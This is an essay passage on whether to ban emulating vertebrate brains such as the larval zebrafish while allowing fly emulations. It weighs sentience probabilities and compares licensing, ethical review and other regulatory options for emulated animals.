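Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue from anatomical evidence that the central complex, a structure in the insect brain, models the insect's moving body in its surroundings, much as the midbrain does in vertebrates.

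Insects often carry on as normal after severe injuries, which is some evidence against their feeling pain. A 1927 article by an entomologist included a photograph of a dragonfly eating its own detached abdomen. Birch replies that insects may deal with such injuries outside the brain, and that they do react to intense heat.

Researchers have not yet run most of the equivalent tests on larval zebrafish. Birch's categories depend on how much evidence there is, so a larva could be more likely than a fly to feel pain and still rank below it.

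There is some reason to think the zebrafish larva is more likely than the fly to have feelings. The larva has a vertebrate midbrain, whereas the fly has only structures that seem to have a similar function. Birch accepts that the anatomical case for insects needs an extra assumption, which many people will doubt. The assumption is that a midbrain supports feeling because of the general kind of computation it performs, regardless of how neurons carry it out.

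Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the view that feeling needs a vertebrate midbrain, and another 20% to the view that anything doing similar work is enough. They think there is a 60% chance that the larva's midbrain is developed enough and an 80% chance that the fly's central complex really does similar work. Leaving out all other theories, the chances that each animal feels are:

Larva: (0.2 + 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.24

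Fly: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The larva comes out ahead even though its midbrain may be unfinished. This is the best defence of the line, but it is much weaker for software than for animals. If feeling needs a vertebrate midbrain because it needs living cells of a certain kind, neither emulation feels anything. The emulated fish keeps its advantage only if feeling depends on details of the midbrain's workings that a program can copy and that an insect brain lacks. Say that each of these possibilities gets half of the first 20%. For emulations that copy everything relevant, the chances become:

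Emulated larva: (0.1 + 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.18

Emulated fly: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The difference nearly disappears. If the fish model left out the fine details, as a model with only point neurons might, its chance of being sentient would fall to 0.12, below the fly's. These numbers are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. Anyone who thinks software can feel has already accepted much of what Birch needs to assume about insects.

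A defender of the line could accept all this and ban fly emulations too. Birch points out that arguments from consistency can work in either direction. The comparison is a reason to treat the two emulations alike, but it doesn't settle whether to allow both or ban both.

Someone who fears emulated mice or people might also defend the line, whatever they think a fish feels. Zanichelli and colleagues expect successful emulations of small animals to help justify large investments in emulating mammals, so this person might want to stop at the first vertebrate, before that money arrives. But a successful fly emulation would also attract investors, and a rule against emulating mammals would address the fear more directly.

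### What stopping before fish would cost

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the larval zebrafish as one of the few vertebrates with a brain small enough to map in full with current techniques. The larval zebrafish also seems to be the only vertebrate in which modellers can check a network against both the activity and the wiring of the same animal's brain.

The fly can't yet replace the fish for this purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues list collecting both kinds of data from a fly as a project somebody should take on. One group has scanned a whole fly brain 28 times a second, but only after surgically removing the breathing tubes that scatter light. Its microscope could only distinguish points at least about 10 micrometres apart in depth, while a typical neuron's cell body in the central brain is 2 to 6 micrometres across. This problem may be avoidable because the cell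 bodies form an outer layer, which a microscope could record without looking deep into the brain.

The fish is also one of three animals in Zanichelli and colleagues' "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, flies and fish, and use them to find out which biological details a faithful emulation needs. For example, a modeller could simulate the larva with and without astroglia and see whether it still gave up when swimming failed. If a detail were unnecessary in the fly, researchers could use the fish to test whether a vertebrate could also do without it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a brain of under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and say researchers must find out which details matter before attempting mammals.

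How much this matters depends on whether anyone should emulate mammals. The authors see minimal clinical or industrial use for a model of the larva, so most of its practical value is as a step towards emulating larger brains, which a line at vertebrates would also forbid. Someone who supports the line for mice and humans therefore loses mainly basic science by stopping before fish, while someone who hopes to test treatments on an emulated mouse loses an important step. Usefulness isn't a reason to prefer the fly either, since Zanichelli and colleagues see only minor clinical and industrial applications for it.

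Birch thinks emulations might have an ethical benefit by replacing some experiments on living animals. This is plausible for experiments that silence a group of neurons and observe the effect, but much less plausible for drug tests, because drugs often act on receptors, which a standard wiring diagram mostly leaves out.

The scientific loss also depends on the rule's wording. The emulation rule would still allow a whole-brain model that used firing rates instead of spikes. Such a model could use nearly everything in the Fish Fire&Wire dataset, because the activity recording is probably too slow to show individual spikes. That version of the line would therefore do little harm to science, but it would also give little protection.

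A pause of a few years would do little harm. No patient's treatment depends on a virtual larva, and researchers could use the time to improve fly models and run the missing tests of pain on live larvae. A permanent ban is much harder to justify. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends testing whether each precaution is proportionate, which includes asking whether it is reasonably necessary and consistent with the treatment of similar cases. A permanent line at vertebrates does badly on consistency because it would still allow emulations of flies, which are a similar case. It is also not reasonably necessary if a milder rule would reduce the risk about as much.

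### How other rules would treat this fish

The table compares the main alternatives, assuming that someone could build a good emulation of each animal.

| Approach | Could people emulate a six-day-old larva? | Could people emulate an adult fly? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and a code of practice | Yes, with a licence | Yes, with a licence | Developers hide their work or follow a weak code |
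| Ethical review | Yes, if a panel approves the experiment | Yes, on the same terms if the rule covers insects | Panels copy weak rules for live animals |
| Ban on simulating injury or distress | Yes, without harmful inputs | Yes, without harmful inputs | Distress arises in some other way |
| Ban on emulating vertebrates and adult insects | No | No | People keep using fly data that is already public |
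| No line | Yes | Yes | Nobody has to look for suffering |
| Run-ahead principle | Depends on the rule, which should come before the model | Depends on the rule, which is already urgent | Regulators prepare for the wrong kind of model |

Birch's licensing scheme would require a licence for work that carries even a small risk of creating a sentience candidate, so nobody would first have to decide whether a larva is one. For farmed animals, he would license work on investigation priorities as well as sentience candidates, partly so that less depends on the difficult judgement of which category an animal belongs in.

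Birch also suggests what a code of practice for artificial sentience might contain. Developers would have to explain how the benefits could balance the risks, and an independent panel would assess the explanation. Developers would also have to immediately publish any behaviour regarded as a sign of sentience in animals, and disclose how many possible sentience candidates they had produced and of what kind. For emulated larvae, a code could limit the number of copies, require a virtual body that responds to swimming, and oblige developers to stop any model that stayed passive for long periods.

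Disclosure would be the hardest part to enforce, because technology companies tend to resist it. British animal research offers a compromise. Researchers must justify their plans to a panel, and its members must keep the plans confidential.

A single regulator could also be careless or too close to the industry. Chomanski argues that competing institutions are more likely to protect emulations than one central authority. He treats a being as less vulnerable if several independent parties could supply what it needs. Competition could help an emulated person, who might appeal to a rival institution. An emulated larva couldn't complain or ask to move, so it would benefit only if outsiders could inspect the model and had a reason to do so.

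Ethical review would control individual experiments. Birch recommends it for lab-grown brain tissue that is a sentience candidate, with harms and benefits weighed as they are in animal research. A panel might let a virtual larva swim against a current but refuse to allow 10,000 repeats of a heat test. The panel would need a way to measure harm in software. Copying the rules for live animals might also achieve very little. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes that AI systems with some chance of being conscious should get the same legal protection as other sentient beings, but Birch objects that some countries give those beings hardly any. The US Animal Welfare Act, for example, does not cover fish.

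A ban on simulating injury or distress would affect few researchers, since most current models concern vision, swimming or general brain activity. The rule could list forbidden inputs, such as activating the nociceptors, so an inspector wouldn't have to recognise pain in the model's activity. But the Fish Fire&Wire recording includes a test in which the larva's swimming stopped working. If that counts as distress, modellers would need an exemption to check their model against that part. The ban would also miss unintended distress, which might come from badly adjusted connection strengths or the lack of a body.

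Extending the line to adult insects would remove the inconsistency between the fly and the fish, but it would also outlaw any adult fly model complete enough to count as an emulation, even though thousands of people could already have the wiring data. Researchers could still emulate the worm and perhaps a larval fruit fly, whose brain has roughly 10,000 neurons. A rule that covered only Birch's sentience candidates would, more strangely, forbid emulating the adult fly but allow emulating the larval fish, which is the reverse of the vertebrate line.

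Having no line would suit people who think software can't feel, and it would spare researchers a lot of paperwork. The danger is that nobody would have a reason to find out whether software can feel. Birch warns of this in insect farming, where a company may find it easier not to know whether its animals can suffer. A company that ran a million virtual larvae would have the same incentive not to find out.

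Birch would want a government to adopt its rule early, whichever rule it chose. Under his run-ahead principle, regulation should go further than current technology warrants and account for where the technology could credibly lead. Present models of the larva alone would not prompt a government to act, but Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of flies and small fish could arrive within the decade.

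Acting early means relying on forecasts, which can be badly wrong. Birch once thought an emulation that behaved like a real worm might soon be available, but it had still not arrived when he wrote his book. Regulators could revise a licensing code as the models changed, whereas a ban written around five technical requirements might miss the first model that warranted concern.
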